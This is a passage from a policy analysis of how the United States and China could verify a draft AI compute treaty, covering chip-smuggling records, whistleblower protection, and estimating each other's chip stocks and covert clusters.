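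Researchers who rely on open records face the same problem. C4ADS, a Washington research group, used Chinese government records, trade data from South-East Asia and corporate data to trace restricted Nvidia chips (C4ADS, 2026). It found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 of the chips, and identified 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, those shipments would contain only 335 to 450 chips. Though small, these are documented batches that a verifier could compare with a register. Now that C4ADS has published its methods, Chinese officials could stop releasing the records.

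The draft treaty threatens sources more directly. Its technical body has to give everything it receives, unfiltered, to both the United States and China. Read literally, this means an American tip or a Chinese whistleblower's report about a hidden Chinese site would go to Beijing, possibly before inspectors reached the site. Other clauses protect whistleblowers' identities, but if only a dozen people knew about a site, the report itself might identify the source. Washington could withhold its best evidence, but it would then have trouble justifying an inspection. Negotiators would need to add an exception for this kind of information.

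The draft treaty presumes approval for chip sales between members, so sellers would have less reason to disguise the buyer, and their records would become more accurate. But most of the cases behind Epoch AI's smuggling estimate exist because American law forbids the sales. If the sales were legal, prosecutors would bring fewer cases, and analysts would know less about how secret purchases work and how often they escape notice. The remaining secret buyers would be the ones that mattered most, such as a government deliberately breaking the cap.

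### Could China count American chips?

China would face the same task in estimating American compute, but would start with much better public data. The largest compute owners in Epoch AI's data are American companies that report to shareholders. Another Epoch AI dataset gives the location, hardware and power draw of individual clusters. State of AI Report's *Compute Index* counts Nvidia chips by owner up to October 2026, and separates those in use from those that companies are installing or have only announced. Many American building permits are also public, and Chinese satellites can photograph the construction sites.

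China's error might therefore be fairly small as a percentage, but it could still be very large in number of chips. The American share of the world's AI compute, about 72 per cent, was roughly 14.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. An error of just 5 per cent would be over 700,000 H100e, more than Epoch AI's median estimate of all the compute smuggled into China. A secret cluster of 100,000 H100e would be 0.7 per cent of the American stock, but almost 6 per cent of ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China. If the agreement limits training runs, China would probably find it harder to rule out a hidden American project than the United States would to rule out a Chinese one.

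Some American chips are also hard to see in company accounts. Google designs its own chips and uses many of them itself, so those chips never appear as sales to outside customers. A classified programme could buy through a contractor. Scher and colleagues expect even classified programmes to have obtained their chips through traceable channels. But the records belong to companies such as Nvidia and TSMC, and American investigators have far more power to demand them than Chinese investigators do.

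Chinese intelligence could fill part of the gap. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) warns that American data centres rely on key components made in China, many of which could be compromised for surveillance. Even without tampering, Beijing could ask Chinese suppliers how many parts they had sold and to whom, and use the answers to estimate the size of the sites. But a secret American project would presumably avoid Chinese parts.

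In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's scenario, one participant thinks both governments could probably build covert projects with more compute and knowledge than outsiders have. A reciprocal agreement would therefore have to give Chinese inspectors some access to American sales records. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors could check samples instead of complete records, and they allow less intrusive monitoring at sensitive sites. Sampling would protect most customers' secrets, but if the sample left out military and intelligence agencies, inspectors would miss the buyers China had most reason to suspect.
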